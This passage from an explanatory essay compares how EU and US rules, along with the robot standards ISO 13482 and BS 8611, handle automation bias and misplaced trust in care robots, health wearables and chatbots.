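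The European Union's July amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), narrowed the meaning of "safety component", one of the grounds for classifying AI in a product as high-risk. The component must now be intended to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, and the provider determines its purpose. AI that only assists the user or adds convenience doesn't count. The maker of a care robot might therefore describe a medication reminder as assistance and an oven warning as a safety function, although a false reminder could do more harm than a false oven warning.

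The amendment also removed machinery, which would include many home robots, from the Act's full high-risk regime. According to the commentary *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, the Commission must instead write the high-risk requirements into the EU's machinery rules, and these should apply by 2 August 2028. The requirements include Article 14, so its provision on automation bias should apply to these robots through the machinery rules.

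A robot or chatbot with a medical purpose also has to meet the EU's medical device rules. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment falls into class IIa by default, and into higher classes if a wrong decision could cause serious deterioration or death. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* criticizes the rules for using the maker's intent to determine whether software informs a decision or drives it, because an AI's actual influence depends on how people behave. A tool meant only to inform users is in effect making their decisions if they follow nearly every suggestion.

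### The American line between wellness and medicine

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised two guidance documents on 6 January 2026. In *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) consider it unusual that the agency made such substantial changes without seeking public comment. Neither document is legally binding, but both set out for manufacturers which products the agency does not intend to regulate.

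Under *General Wellness* (2026), the FDA doesn't intend to examine low-risk products meant only to support a healthy lifestyle. Wellness uses include stress and sleep management, and a watch may use an optical sensor to estimate heart rate variability and relate it to stress or recovery. Whether a product qualifies depends on what its maker claims about it.

| Wellness | Medical |
|---|---|
| Helps manage stress | Helps treat an anxiety disorder |
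| Tracks sleep, work and exercise, which may help people live well with anxiety | Monitors or manages a disease |
| Suggests that a professional's evaluation may help | Names a disease or calls the reading abnormal |

Under FDA's policy, a wellness product may not show values that mimic clinical ones unless the maker has validated them. A watch that estimates blood pressure needs evidence that its figures are accurate. The requirement doesn't seem to apply to a stress score from 0 to 100, which resembles no clinical value, even though that score is the hardest number on the watch to check. FDA adds that inclusion under the policy doesn't establish that a product is safe or effective, but a wearer is unlikely to know this.

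The policy can also make notifications less clear. A watch that detects uneven heartbeats can suggest that a professional's evaluation could help, but it cannot name a possible irregular rhythm or recommend an electrocardiogram unless the maker treats the function as a medical device. Alerting relatives doesn't by itself change a product's regulatory status, since one of the FDA's examples of unregulated software tells family members about a user's unhealthy eating.

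Under the second document, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), some software that supports medical decisions is not regulated as a device if it gives recommendations to health professionals who can independently review the basis for them. The FDA gives automation bias as one reason for this condition, and expects the bias to grow when a decision is urgent. In some cases, developers may need usability tests to show that professionals can carry out this review. The agency replaced the 6 January version of the document on 29 January, and Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) reproduces the new text.

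Patients and carers don't come under this exemption, so software that gives them medical recommendations counts as a device. The stricter rule is sensible because they have less knowledge to help them catch an error. In practice, however, the FDA generally doesn't enforce device rules on software that helps patients manage their own condition without suggesting specific treatment, according to its page *Does Device Software Functions (DSF) and Mobile Medical Applications (MMA) Guidance Apply*. A care robot's simple reminder to take a tablet would probably fall into this category.

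General chatbots also mostly operate outside the device rules, according to the review *Generative AI and health misinformation*. This is again because the rules depend on intended use, and even the makers of the chatbots that graded Fowler's heart say their products aren't for diagnosis. A rule based on behaviour would depend on how many users treat such an answer as a diagnosis.

### Standards for care robots

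ISO 13482, an international standard published in 2014, sets safety requirements for personal care robots, including mobile servants such as the Care-O-bot, wearable robots that support movement, and robots that carry people. It doesn't cover medical devices, watches or chatbots without a robot body. It mostly deals with physical dangers such as collisions, falls and batteries, but it also covers wrong autonomous decisions. Designers can reduce the risk from these by making the decisions more reliable or by limiting their effects. For example, a dispenser can refuse to release a second tablet too soon. But when a robot only tells someone, wrongly, that they have missed a dose, the harm depends on whether they believe it, and the standard has no test for that.

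BS 8611, a British guide to the ethical design of robots first published in 2016, addresses the problem more directly. It asks designers to assess deception, unnecessary human likeness and addiction to robots as hazards alongside physical ones, and it recommends validation with users to check several of them. That validation could easily include a planted-error test. However, the guide is voluntary and sets no numerical limit on misplaced trust, so a maker could follow it by asking a few users whether they understood that the robot was a machine.
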